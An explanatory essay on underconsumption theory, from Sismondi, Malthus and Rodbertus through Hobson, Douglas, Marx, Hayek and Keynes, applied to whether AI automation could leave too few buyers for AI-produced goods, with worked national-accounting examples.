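# Underconsumption Theory and the Demand for AI-Produced Goods

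## What the question asks and how output becomes income

Underconsumption theory holds that slumps or long stagnation happen because consumers spend too little relative to what an economy produces. In its best-known version, employers pay workers less than the value of what they make, so workers cannot buy all of it and some goes unsold. Few economists now accept the theory in that form, because other consumers also buy goods, as do businesses and governments. AI has revived the worry behind it. If machines take over a large part of paid work and produce more than the workers did, wages fall while output rises, which raises the question of who buys the goods.

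Martin Ford, who ran a software company, gave the modern argument its usual form in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He pointed out that a market economy distributes purchasing power mainly through jobs. Wage earners are "the same individuals who buy the products produced", and the machines that replace them don't buy those products. In Ford's thought experiment, consumers are lights moving through a tunnel lined with advertisements, and each light's brightness represents that person's purchasing power. The first firms to automate save on wages and lose almost no customers, so their owners' lights brighten. Once nearly every firm has automated, firms lose more in sales than they save in wages. They respond with more layoffs, and eventually the owners' lights dim too.

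Ford argues that the richer owners wouldn't make up the difference. He says that someone with an hour to sell $50 phones should pick a room of a thousand ordinary people over a room containing Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. This example concerns the number of customers for one product, and doesn't address what the two billionaires do with the rest of their money. Ford also checked his argument against the slave economy of the American South, where most people had little to spend but the planters stayed rich for two centuries. He attributed their lasting wealth to cotton exports, since buyers outside the South supplied the demand, but a world economy has no outside buyers.

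Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, raised the question again in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (July 2026). He expects AI to destroy millions of jobs, and doubts that shorter working weeks would help, because employers would cut pay along with hours. He worries that few people will be able to afford what AI produces, and that AI companies are worth little without enough customers. These are separate worries, because a product that most people cannot afford may still sell very well.

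### Three claims that need separating

Arguments of this kind usually contain three claims:

- Displaced workers, meaning people who lose paid work because a machine or AI system now does the task, can buy less than before.
- Total spending falls short of potential output, which is what the economy could produce with its workers and machines fully in use. The shortfall is the demand gap: potential output minus what everyone together would plan to spend if firms produced it.
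- Actual output shrinks.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, retells a parable in which all three hold. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners' demand is 200 items a day, while the machines could supply 10,000. This result depends on the assumption that the owners want nothing else, either to consume or to build. Imas thinks conditions that extreme are unlikely in practice, and that displacement is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it.

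Under milder assumptions, AI can leave a worker worse off without creating a demand gap. A translator who loses her clients to an AI system may have to halve her spending, but the clients keep the money they used to pay her and spend it on something else.

Output can still grow when there is a demand gap. Suppose AI raises potential output from 100 to 150, but people would plan to spend only 130 even if firms produced the full 150, leaving a gap of 20. Firms stop making what they cannot sell, which lowers incomes and reduces spending further. Output might settle at 110, which is more than the economy produced before but leaves much of its new capacity unused. Output can also shrink without a shortage of buyers. Imas describes a model in which automation lowers wages, people save less out of them, and the stock of machines gradually shrinks.

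### Where the value of output goes

Working out which of these claims follows from falling wages takes a little national accounting. Suppose a bakery sells $100,000 of bread in a year and pays other firms $30,000 for flour and electricity. The remaining $70,000 is its value added, the part of the bread's value that the bakery itself created. From this it pays $40,000 in wages, $5,000 in interest to a bank, $8,000 in rent for its land and $3,000 in production taxes. The owner keeps the other $14,000 as profit. These five amounts always add up to the bakery's value added, because profit is whatever remains after the other four.

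Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by all the producers in a country. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in its glossary entry *Income approach*, therefore measures GDP as a sum of incomes and costs: employee compensation, taxes on production and imports less subsidies, the net surplus of businesses, and an allowance for wear on buildings and machines. Profit, interest and rent come from the net surplus. All three are capital income, which is income from owning things.

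Statisticians also estimate total income separately, as gross domestic income (GDI). GDI equals GDP in principle, but the estimates differ because they draw on different data, as the textbook chapter *Measuring Total Income* explains. It gives US GDP for 2010 as $14.75 trillion and GDI as $14.58 trillion. BEA (2026) also reported different growth rates for the second quarter of 2026, with real GDP growing at 1.5% a year and real GDI at 2.2%. Neither discrepancy means that some output failed to generate income.

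The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the US it is at a record low. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 60 to 65% in the decades after the Second World War. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, traces the 52.8% figure to a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that starts in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6% in the third quarter. Because the measures differ, the gap between the two figures does not show a three-point drop in one quarter. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before modern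 AI. Output grew in the second quarter while the labour share was at a record low, so a falling share evidently does not have to shrink the economy immediately.

### Who buys the output

The same GDP can be added up from the buyers' side:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because some of the spending in the other categories goes to foreign goods. Consumption is the largest category. In the textbook's 2010 figures, US households spent $10.4 trillion on consumption, about 70% of GDP, while employees earned $8.0 trillion in pay and benefits. Households spent over $2 trillion more than employees earned, even though workers also paid taxes and saved. The difference came from other sources, such as self-employment, dividends, interest, public benefits and borrowing. Wage earners and buyers overlap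 heavily but are not exactly the same people.

Investment here means spending on new machines, buildings, software and data centres. Buying shares does not count, because it passes an existing claim from one owner to another. The $3.2 trillion of AI deals that Reich cites for the first half of 2026 therefore overstates investment, since it includes takeovers. A takeover adds to demand only if someone spends the proceeds on new goods.

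BEA's *Glossary* (2016) also counts changes in business inventories as investment, and these include finished goods awaiting sale. If a carmaker builds 100 cars and sells 90, statisticians record the other ten as investment by the carmaker. Recorded spending therefore equals recorded output in depressions and booms alike, so their equality proves nothing about demand. If the carmaker didn't plan to keep those ten cars, it will build fewer next year, which is why the definition of the demand gap refers to planned spending.

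Saving is the income that people neither consume nor pay in tax. A company that retains its profit is saving on its owners' behalf. In an economy with no government and no foreign trade, the accounts reduce to two lines:

output = consumption + saving

output = consumption + investment

So recorded saving equals recorded investment, which includes the unwanted cars. But planned saving and planned investment can differ. If the economy produced at its potential, the demand gap would be the amount people wanted to save minus the amount firms wanted to invest.

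How much people save depends on their propensity to consume, the fraction of income they spend on consumption. A person who earns $50,000 and consumes $45,000 has a propensity of 0.9. The same person might consume only $600 of an extra $1,000, and economists use this fraction, 0.6, to estimate how a change in income affects spending.

### Say's law

In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, Jean-Baptiste Say concluded from the link between output and income that "it is production which opens a demand for products." A farmer buys cloth with the proceeds of a harvest, and buys more when the harvest is good. Money only carries the value from one sale to the next purchase. Say accepted that producers could make too much of one thing, but took this as a sign that they had made too little of something else.

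John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* that producing goods gives the community as a whole the means to buy them, since what people offer in exchange is what they have produced. This is a more careful statement of Say's law than the common shorthand "supply creates its own demand", which suggests that anything a firm makes will sell. Mill recognized that "those who have the wants may be without the means." Say's law in this form offers displaced workers no protection, because a person with nothing to sell has no purchasing power, however much the economy produces.

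In barter nobody can sell without buying, but a seller who receives money may hold it for a year. In his 1844 essay *Of the Influence of Consumption on Production*, Mill also conceded that when most people want to sell now and buy later, goods of nearly every kind can go unsold at the same time. He thought this could only be temporary, because those who had sold without buying would buy in the end. Stated carefully, then, Say's law holds that production generates enough income to buy the whole output, but it leaves open whether the people who receive that income spend it promptly.

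In arguing against a lasting glut, Mill imagined rich people who want nothing more and reinvest their savings from habit. He answered in the *Principles* that they spend those savings "in employing labour", so the purchasing power passes to workers, who have plenty of unmet wants. If machines need hardly any workers, less purchasing power reaches workers this way. The savings still buy machines, and somebody still earns income from making them, but that person may be another owner rather than a worker.

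Ford and the economist Robin Hanson had a similar argument in 2009. In *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that if labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, and producers can turn to making what the rich want. Ford answered in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong* that the problem is the level of total output, however income is shared, and that consumption and investment would both collapse if mass layoffs came quickly. Hanson is right that the shares must sum to one, but they do so at any level of output, so his accounting cannot rule out Ford's slump. Ford's evidence, a chart of US output running below potential after the financial crisis, shows that demand gaps happen, but a banking crisis is a poor test of what automation does.

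### An example economy

A small invented economy illustrates these arguments with numbers. It produces output worth 100 a year, which is also its potential output. Workers receive 60 in wages and owners receive 40 in profits, which here means all capital income. Workers consume everything they earn. Owners consume half of whatever they receive and save the rest. Firms plan to invest 20. There is no government or foreign trade, and machines do not wear out.

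| | Income | Consumption | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Owners | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Consumption of 80 and investment of 20 add up to the output of 100, so firms sell everything they make and the demand gap is zero. The labour share is 60%, so the wage-output gap (the value of output minus the wages paid to produce it) is 40.

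## The old claim that workers cannot buy back what they produce

In the example economy, workers earn 60 while output is worth 100. The best-known underconsumption argument treats the remaining 40 as goods without a buyer. It runs as follows:

1. Workers and their families make up the great majority of buyers.
2. Employers pay workers less than the value of what they produce, since otherwise there would be no profit.
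3. Workers cannot keep spending more than they earn.
4. Therefore part of the output has no buyer.

Layoffs do not close the gap, because the workers who keep their jobs still earn less than their output is worth. On this argument, every business contributes to a slump by making a profit, so a slump can start without a bank failure or a bad harvest.

Bleaney (1976), in *Underconsumption Theories*, a Marxist history of the subject, defines an underconsumption theory as one which holds that a capitalist economy naturally tends towards depression unless something offsets the tendency, and that the cause is a persistent shortage of demand for consumption goods. This definition is weaker than the one people often use, in which weak consumption is the only cause of slumps and depression is permanent. It allows for long booms, as long as something such as heavy wartime spending holds the tendency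 off. It excludes theories that blame stagnation on weak investment, and theories in which consumers merely lead the ups and downs of an ordinary business cycle.

Writers in this tradition disagree about where purchasing power is lost. In wage-gap versions, the wage-output gap is the leak, because money that employers don't pay to workers is never spent on goods. In over-saving versions, the owners of businesses and land receive enough income to buy the rest of the output, but they save it or hold it back. In the example economy, the leak is 40 on the wage-gap view and 20 on the over-saving view, since owners spend half their income on consumption. Bleaney makes nearly the same distinction, tracing one strand to the Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi, who stressed how income is distributed, and another to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who stressed how much people save.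 On the wage-gap view, the remedy has to be a larger share for workers, while the over-saving view also allows for a remedy in which the rich spend more.

### Wages that fall behind output

Sismondi, in *Political Economy*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1810s, defined the subject as the study of how to give the greatest number of people the highest degree of physical happiness. He counted a rise in output as success only if people could enjoy it. He had begun as a follower of Adam Smith, but the commercial crises after the Napoleonic Wars changed his mind. In *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819), he argued that people buy according to their incomes, not their desires, and that they pay for this year's output largely out of last year's income. Income can catch up when output grows slowly, but when manufacturers race to produce more at lower cost, and hold wages down to do it,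 output outgrows income and goods go unsold.

Machines could make this worse. Sismondi's example was the stocking frame, a knitting machine that let one worker do the work of a hundred. He thought the original invention did no harm, because stockings had been a luxury and became cheap enough for the poorest people, so the market grew with output. But he thought a second improvement on that scale would be a national misfortune, because the number of people buying stockings could hardly rise any further, so the number of people making them would fall.

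In a passage that appears in *Functional socialism*, Sismondi blamed the harm done by machines on the unfair way society shared out what they produced, not on improvements to the machines. *A Characterisation of Economic Romanticism*, Lenin's 1897 attack on Sismondi and his Russian admirers, quotes one of those admirers, who likewise argued that machines hurt workers only in an economy where higher productivity does not raise workers' consumption. This puts Sismondi mainly among the wage-gap writers, although he also worried about speed.

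Sismondi visited England in 1826 and believed he was watching his theory come true. He reported that a third of the workshops had closed and that the shops were overstocked. Manufacturers were offering goods at half what they cost to make, and steam engines were replacing workers. But England was then coming out of the banking panic of 1825, which would have emptied workshops even if wages had kept up with output.

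As Lenin notes, he thought an increase in wealth was beneficial only when it came gradually and no part of the economy grew much faster than the rest. He therefore wanted governments to restrain the race to produce and to protect small farms and workshops, but he admitted that he was more certain of the problem than of the remedy.

The Prussian economist Karl Rodbertus gave the wage-gap argument its most exact form in *Overproduction and Crises*, a set of public letters from 1850–51. He asks the reader to imagine 100,000 labourers who grow 10 million bushels of grain a year. Each earns 50 bushels, so together they receive half of the harvest. Fifty years later, the same number of labourers grow 20 million bushels and still earn 50 bushels each. They are no worse fed, but their share of the harvest has fallen to a quarter. Even a raise to 80 bushels each would give them only 40%, and they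 would need 100 to keep their original half.

Rodbertus thought that employers would rarely pay the 100. Labourers have only their hours to sell and will go hungry if they don't sell them, so they settle for a wage that meets their most urgent needs. Those needs are a fixed quantity of food, clothing and fuel, so when labour becomes more productive, the owners of land and capital take the increase.

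Rodbertus used values rather than quantities to show how this produces a glut. He assumed that when labour becomes twice as productive, the price of each bushel falls by half. If a bushel first sells for 1 thaler, the old harvest of 10 million bushels is worth 10 million thalers, and the labourers can spend 5 million. The doubled harvest is still worth 10 million thalers, but the labourers still receive only 5 million bushels, now worth 2.5 million thalers. Had they kept their half of the harvest, they would still have 5 million thalers, enough to buy twice as much grain as before. Rodbertus put the working classes at four-fifths or five-sixths of society. Owners therefore expand production while the largest group of buyers has less and less to spend on their goods.

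This was Rodbertus's answer to Say and to David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the previous generation. He accepted that products exchange for products, and that there could be no general glut if everyone kept the full value of what they made. But workers do not own what they make. In his words, "purchasing-power to-day is only share in the product."

His theory is subtler than the popular argument in one respect. He held that if the workers' share stayed constant, gluts would not occur until everyone had as much as they wanted, even if owners took a large part of the product. In his theory, a wage-output gap of 40% would do no harm if it stayed at 40%, but it does damage by widening as productivity rises. He therefore proposed a law to stop the workers' share from falling, rather than the abolition of profit. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg observed that he spent thirty years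 restating this one idea of a declining wage share, which he blamed for both poverty and crises.

### Income that owners save

Malthus worried that landlords and capitalists might save too much. John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) quotes the letters in which Malthus argued the point with Ricardo. Rich people can spend their income on what Malthus called unproductive consumption, such as fine clothes, large houses and servants, or they can save it and use it to employ people making more goods for sale. If many of them switch to saving at once, they increase the supply of goods while cutting their own purchases.

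At first this looks like prosperity. The new capital creates what Malthus called "an unnatural demand for labour", so workers do well and profits shrink. When profits become too small to make production worthwhile, employers cut back and the demand for labour drops suddenly. Low profits, rather than low wages, cause this slump. In one letter Malthus described the danger as a division of output between labour and profits that leaves owners too little incentive.

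Malthus tested the idea by asking what would happen to the demand for commodities if people consumed only bread and water for six months. Goods would pile up in warehouses, contrary to Say's claim that production creates its own market. At the opposite extreme, a nation that saved nothing could not add to its capital. Malthus concluded that some rate of saving in between must be best for growth, although economists might never be able to calculate it. When saving exceeded that rate, he thought landlords and capitalists should consume more.

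Julius von Kirchmann, to whom Rodbertus addressed his letters, combined the two complaints. As Rodbertus summarizes his view, seven-eighths of the population could afford only necessities, and the remaining eighth could afford more but preferred to save. The savers invested in ships, barns, spinning machines and workshops, which soon produced more goods. If these were ordinary goods, the rich did not want them and the poor could not pay for them. If they were luxuries, the poor were even less able to buy them, and the rich would rather save.

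Kirchmann also explained why the problem was easy to miss. While workers are building and equipping a factory, they earn wages and buy goods, so investment seems to create its own market. Once the machines start running, the builders' jobs end and the factory's output reaches shops whose customers are no richer than before. He compared society to thirsty travellers who find a spring in the desert. A few take control of it, allow the others only a few drops, drink what they can, and let half of the water run into the sand.

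#### Hobson and Mummery

John A. Hobson and Albert Mummery revived the over-saving argument in *The Physiology of Industry* (1889), after it had almost disappeared from English economics. Hobson was a schoolteacher, and Mummery was a businessman better known as a mountaineer. According to Hobson, a professor who read the book thought it about as rational as trying to prove that the earth is flat, and had him barred from teaching economics in London's university extension courses.

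Their argument, which Keynes quotes at length, starts from the purpose of capital. Factories, machines and stocks of materials are useful only because they help to supply consumers, so the amount of capital a community can use depends on how much it consumes. Saving adds to capital and reduces consumption at the same time, so people who save too much end up with more capital than is needed to supply what they consume.

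To see the difficulty, suppose that income worth 20 shifts from workers to owners in the example economy while output stays at 100. Workers still consume all they earn. Owners still save half their income, and in this example they spend all of those savings on new machines.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 60 |
| Consumption | 80 | 70 |
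| New machines | 20 | 30 |

Everything sells in the first year, because owners buy more machines as consumers buy fewer goods. But the economy is now adding capacity faster than before to supply a smaller consumer market. If consumption does not recover, the new machines stand idle, and owners have little reason to order more. Hobson and Mummery inferred that in modern industrial countries "consumption limits production and not production consumption".

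Hobson and Mummery expected critics to answer that excess saving would correct itself, because the return on saving would fall and people would save less. They replied that a fall in profit can reduce saving in only two ways. People may spend more, which is unlikely while their incomes are falling, or they may produce less, which leaves less income to save. Hobson and Mummery agreed that the second route reduces saving, and said that it is exactly what happens in a depression.

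In *The Economics of Unemployment*, Hobson (1922) attributed excess saving to the rich. He argued that people's needs would keep spending and saving in balance if income were distributed fairly equally. When it is distributed very unequally, he thought, the rich receive more than they can use even for luxury, and the surplus accumulates almost automatically. His remedy was to move that surplus to people or purposes that would absorb it, through a larger share of income for workers, state spending, or both.

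Hobson's main evidence was the First World War. More than twenty million men left ordinary work for the armies, yet the belligerent countries consumed far more than before the war, mostly for military purposes. He took this as proof that industry normally runs well below its capacity for lack of buyers. The war does suggest that there was considerable spare capacity and that enormous spending could put it to use. It is weaker evidence of what had caused the spare capacity, because the extra spending came mostly from governments and their borrowing, not from redistributing the savings of the rich.

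Hobson also observed that workers and manufacturers both acted as if the market were limited. Workers practised "ca' canny", or deliberate slow working, for fear of using up the available jobs. Manufacturers formed trusts to hold output down and keep prices from collapsing. Hobson presented this behaviour as evidence that the belief was widespread and left the question of its truth for later in his book.

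#### Foster and Catchings

In the United States, William Trufant Foster, a former college president, and Waddill Catchings, a banker, attributed the shortfall in demand to saving by companies rather than by rich households. In *Profits* (1925), they argued that businesses do not pay out enough money for consumers to buy everything businesses produce at the prices they need to charge.

Suppose companies produce goods priced at $100 million, pay out $90 million to workers, suppliers and shareholders, and retain $10 million of profit. Even if every dollar paid out reaches a consumer who spends it, consumers are $10 million short. If the companies leave the retained profit in the bank, $10 million of goods go unsold. If they instead spend it on a new factory, the builders receive the $10 million and can buy the remaining goods, which solves the problem temporarily. But the factory soon adds to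 the supply of goods without a matching increase in consumers' money. The same money has paid for two rounds of production before anyone has used it to buy the goods from the first.

Household saving has the same effect in Foster and Catchings's theory. They called saving a dilemma because companies and families have good reasons to save, and industry needs their savings to grow, so they did not ask anyone to stop. In *The Road to Plenty* (1928), they proposed that the federal government track consumer income and add to it when it fell behind output, chiefly by spending on public works. Until the government did this, they thought, bank credit and new construction could keep a boom going, but only while both continued to grow.

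### Major Douglas's A+B theorem

Clifford Hugh Douglas, a British engineer who wrote as Major Douglas, made a stranger claim in *Credit-Power and Democracy* (1920). He divided a factory's payments into two groups:

- **A payments** go to individuals as wages, salaries and dividends.
- **B payments** go to other organizations for raw materials, bank charges and other outside costs.

The factory has to recover both kinds of payment in its prices, so its goods cost at least A + B. The individuals it pays receive only A. Douglas concluded that people cannot buy the whole product unless they get purchasing power at least equal to B from some other source.

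Suppose a furniture factory pays £600 a week to its staff and shareholders (A), plus £300 to a sawmill for timber and £100 to a bank for a loan that financed its machines (B). A week's furniture has to sell for at least £1,000 to cover these payments, but the factory has given individuals only £600 to spend. If every business has similar accounts, consumers as a group receive £600 for every £1,000 of goods on sale.

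The sawmill pays wages too, so part of the £300 also becomes somebody's income, but Douglas argued that workers receive and spend this income before the furniture goes on sale. The sawmill cut the timber months ago, and its workers have since spent their wages on food and rent, but the cost of their labour is still in the price of this week's furniture. The machines are an even clearer case, because the people who built them may have spent their wages years ago. Douglas added that when the factory repays the bank, that money goes out of circulation until the bank lends again. New loans can cover the shortage for a while, but businesses must recover the cost of those loans through later prices.

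Douglas does not fit neatly into either group of theories, because he traced the shortage to the way businesses build old costs into current prices. Low wages cannot explain the shortage in his theory, because A includes dividends and high salaries, and he thought that workers and owners together could not buy the product. Thrift cannot explain it either, because the shortage would exist even if everyone spent their whole income at once. Foster and Catchings come closest to his view, because they also thought that industry pays out less than it charges. Keynes suggested limiting B to money that firms set aside for replacing equipment but are not currently spending, which would turn the theorem into an argument about withheld income.

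Douglas also proposed a different remedy. He wanted the state to issue new credit instead of taxing the rich or raising wages. Part of this credit would go to every citizen as a "national dividend", whether or not they worked. The rest would pay retailers to sell goods below cost.

### Machines that replace workers

Several of these writers connected their theories to machinery that takes over paid work. Malthus was fairly optimistic. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820) he observed that labour-saving inventions usually make goods so much cheaper that sales expand, as had happened with cotton. But he warned that if the market could not expand, the invention would throw people out of work and leave some of the old capital without a use. Kirchmann was gloomier. In Rodbertus's summary, he conceded that new inventions make goods cheaper and better, but argued that they also depress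 wages by taking work away. To the objection that this happens only when an invention is first introduced, he replied, following the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that new inventions keep coming, so the effect never stops.

Douglas expected that as industry used more machinery, a growing share of every price would cover the cost of equipment and less would reach people as pay. His national dividend was partly meant to address this by giving people an income that did not depend on finding work.

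Hobson gave his fullest treatment during the Great Depression, in his half of *Underconsumption*, an exchange with Durbin (Hobson and Durbin 1933). Unlike Douglas, he began by granting that businesses pay out enough income, in wages, profits, interest and rent, to buy everything they produce. Better machinery therefore need not leave goods unsold. If it halves the cost of a product and the price falls to match, the same incomes buy twice as much. During the Industrial Revolution some British manufacturers adopted such machinery and kept all their workers, because their markets were growing so fast.

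Hobson argued that this can happen across the economy only if businesses use the new machinery to the full and workers receive the same proportion of the larger output as they did of the smaller one. He doubted that either condition would hold. The first few firms to get the machinery have an interest in driving out their rivals or reaching agreements with them, after which they can restrict output and keep prices up. Meanwhile, machines take over more of the work, and more of the income from each sale goes to their owners. Because owners save much of what they receive, the economy as a whole saves more.

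Industry may not need the extra saving. Hobson pointed out that a machine costing £1,000 in 1933 might replace one that had cost the same ten years earlier, and produce six times as much with no more labour. A manufacturer who expected sales to stay the same could then buy one machine instead of six. Such machinery raises the incomes from which owners save, while reducing the amount of saving that industry can use. Hobson wrote that an individual can save as large a part of their income as they like, but the economic system as a whole cannot.

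## Why low wages alone do not leave goods unsold

Hobson conceded in 1933 that businesses pay out enough income to buy everything they make. This undermines the simple argument that goods go unsold because wages are less than the value of output, since the difference is also somebody's income. In the example economy, output is 100 and wages are 60, and the remaining 40 goes to the owners. Workers buy 60 of the output, owners buy 20, and firms buy the last 20 as new machines.

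The first three steps of the argument can all be true in this economy: workers make up most of the buyers, they earn less than their output is worth, and they never overspend. The conclusion still fails because it depends on nobody else buying what workers can't. For example, a construction firm can buy a crane that the people who built it could never afford out of their wages.

Major Douglas's version depends on timing. He argued that the sawmill's workers spent their wages long before the furniture made from their timber reached the shops. In his exchange with Durbin, Hobson accepted that people spend this year's income on goods whose costs firms partly paid in earlier years, but he saw no difficulty in this as long as the split between spending and saving stays the same. While shoppers buy this week's furniture, the sawmill is paying wages for timber for next season's furniture, and its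 workers can spend those wages on what is in the shops now. Keynes thought Douglas's A+B theorem contained "much mere mystification". He added that even when firms set money aside and leave it unspent, new investment elsewhere or extra consumption can make up for it.

### The condition for a demand gap

The rest of the output sells only if somebody spends the owners' 40. Suppose the wage share stays at 60% but firms become pessimistic and plan to invest only 10. If they go on producing 100, they sell 60 to workers, 20 to owners and 10 to each other, so 10 goes unsold. They cut output to 90. This lowers wages to 54 and owners' income to 36, so consumption falls to 72 and total sales to 82. Firms cut output again, and sales fall to about 76. The decline stops at an output of 50, where workers earn and spend 30, owners consume 10 of their 20, and firms buy the remaining 10 as investment. A demand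 gap of 10 at potential output has halved production, although the wage share never changed.

Suppose instead that wages fall to 50, owners' income rises to 50, and firms raise investment to 25. Workers buy goods worth 50, owners buy 25 and firms buy 25, so everything sells even though the gap between wages and output has grown from 40 to 50.

| | Wage share | Planned saving at an output of 100 | Planned investment | Demand gap | Output settles at |
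|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Investment falls | 60% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Wages fall, investment rises | 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 | 100 |

The general rule takes three lines to derive. If the economy produced at its potential, total income would equal potential output, and people would plan to consume part of it and save the rest:

potential output = planned consumption + planned saving

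planned spending = planned consumption + planned investment

The demand gap is the first of these totals minus the second. Consumption appears in both, so it cancels:

demand gap = planned saving at potential output − planned investment

Wages do not appear in the formula, so a change in wages can open a gap only by changing saving or investment.

When there is a gap, output falls until saving has shrunk to match investment. In the example economy only owners save, so:

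output = investment ÷ (owners' share of income × fraction of income that owners save)

At the starting point this gives 20 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 100. When investment halves, output does too.

### Ricardo's answer to Malthus

Ricardo denied that this kind of gap could last, because he regarded saving as another form of spending. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), he imagined giving £10,000 to a man who already had £100,000 a year. The man "would not lock it up in a chest". He might spend it on buildings or furniture, use it in his own business, or lend it to someone who would do one of these things. If it was used in business, the money would go on food, clothing and raw materials for newly hired workers. Each of these uses would increase demand, though for different goods.

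Ricardo partly accepted Malthus's example of a nation living on bread and water. He agreed that if everyone gave up luxuries and cared only about accumulating, industry might produce more necessities than people could immediately consume and cause a universal glut. But he thought the glut would be temporary, because wages would be high, the population would grow, and the larger population would consume the surplus. He also found it hard to believe that a country like England would ever devote all its capital and labour to necessities.

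Ricardo is right that the money to buy the whole output exists, but he assumes that someone will spend it. If the rich man lends his £10,000, demand rises only when a borrower spends it, and firms that expect poor sales may not want to borrow. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki independently noticed the simple snag that firms, rather than the households that save, decide how much capital to build.

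### Marx's two remarks

In *Crisis Theory*, a chapter of his *Theories of Surplus Value*, Karl Marx attacked Ricardo for denying that general crises could happen. He was equally scornful of people who blamed crises on low wages. In *Capital Volume II*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1885 after Marx's death, Marx called it "sheer tautology" to say that a lack of paying consumers causes crises. Goods are unsaleable when nobody who can pay for them wants to buy them, so the statement merely describes the crisis again.

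Some writers argued that giving workers a larger share would solve the problem. Marx replied that a crisis always follows a period in which wages rise generally and workers get a larger share of the goods meant for consumption. If low wages caused crises, such a period should prevent one. Engels added a note saying the passage was meant for possible followers of Rodbertus.

The same chapter contains a numerical example in which everything sells although workers receive only half of the value they add. Excluding the cost of materials, one branch makes necessities worth 800 and another makes luxuries worth 200. Each branch pays half the value of its output in wages, for a total of 500, and workers spend all of it on necessities. Owners receive the other 500 and spend 300 on the remaining necessities and 200 on the luxuries.

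The example works because Marx assumes that owners consume their entire income. He pointed out that workers in the luxury trades keep their jobs only as long as the rich keep buying. In a crisis, the rich immediately buy fewer luxuries. Luxury workers then lose their wages and buy fewer necessities, so the slump spreads to businesses that don't sell to the rich.

In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, however, Marx wrote that the ultimate reason for all real crises is "the poverty and restricted consumption of the masses", which he contrasted with industry's drive to expand production as if no such restriction existed. He was arguing against people who blamed crises on a shortage of capital even though factories stood idle and warehouses were full. Without that context, the passage resembles Rodbertus's theory. Marx first imagined a society of only industrialists and workers, without price fluctuations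 or speculation. He thought a crisis there could come only from some industries growing out of proportion to others, or from a mismatch between what owners consume and what they accumulate. He then turned to actual conditions, in which workers can spend only their wages, and owners hire them only when it is profitable.

The two remarks are compatible if poverty is a permanent limit on the market and industry periodically expands beyond it. The masses were poor throughout the 1850s, so their poverty alone cannot explain why a crisis broke out in 1857 and not two years earlier. A wage increase late in a boom doesn't remove the limit. This reading is a reconstruction, because Marx never set out a full theory of crises.

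### Hayek and Durbin on saving that becomes capital

Foster and Catchings offered a $5,000 prize for the best criticism of *Profits* and received 435 entries. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The “Paradox” of Saving* (1929), wrote that the published criticisms attacked details without addressing the theory's fundamental mistake. He granted that Foster and Catchings' conclusion followed from their assumptions, which treated all industry as a single company and held prices and the quantity of money fixed.

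In *The “Paradox” of Saving Part 2* (1929), Hayek objected that Foster and Catchings treated production as a single stage, so they could imagine industry growing only in "width". In their account, a bakery that saves its profit builds a second bakery like the first, and then needs to sell twice as much bread at the old price. Hayek thought saving also pays for longer chains of production. The bakery might order a better oven, which gives work to the people who make ovens and the steel for them. Each loaf then costs less to make, so the bakery can sell more loaves at a lower price without a loss. Foster and Catchings had argued that falling prices destroy profits, but that is true only if costs do not fall as fast.

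Evan Durbin, a young British economist, started from the same point in his reply to Hobson. They agreed that if people save a constant fraction of their income and spend it on capital, costs fall steadily and prices can follow them down. Durbin thought this would work at any constant rate of saving. He conceded more to Hobson about a rising rate. If people start saving a larger fraction of their income, shops and manufacturers of consumer goods lose money, because contracts keep their costs from falling immediately. Their losses damage confidence, investment drops, and a general depression may follow.

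Durbin denied that actual depressions began with growing thrift. If they did, demand for consumer goods should slow down before the crisis. He said it was a familiar fact that this demand is still accelerating when a depression arrives, and that profits on consumer goods keep rising for some time afterwards. He blamed the expansion of bank credit, which raises profits until the banks have to stop expanding it.

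Hobson replied that he had never claimed that the shops fail first. In his account, excessive saving does no visible harm while firms turn it into new plant. Orders for plant then collapse, the workers who made it lose their jobs, and consumer spending falls only after that. Marx's point about wages and Durbin's point about sales are therefore good evidence against the theory that weak consumer spending starts the slump, but they don't rule out a slump that begins with a fall in investment. Neither Marx nor Durbin gave figures for the pattern he described.

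Neither Hayek's argument nor Durbin's covers savings that firms do not want to borrow. Durbin defined the rate of saving as the fraction of income that people spend on new capital, so any saving he discussed was already investment. Hayek's example likewise assumes that the bakery orders its oven. Their arguments show that an economy can sell its output while saving a great deal, provided that firms build capital with the money.

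### What Keynes thought Hobson lacked

Keynes thought *The Physiology of Industry* marked "in a sense, an epoch in economic thought". He credited it with the first explicit statement that firms create capital in response to present and expected consumption, not because people have saved. He also thought Hobson and Mummery stated "one half of the matter" with complete precision when they wrote that consumption limits production.

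Keynes thought underconsumption theorists were mistaken about what happens to excess savings. In their theory, the savings go into machines that later stand idle. He thought this happens only when firms misjudge the market. Firms that foresee weak sales don't order the machines, so unemployment begins among the people who would have built them, without any surplus of machines.

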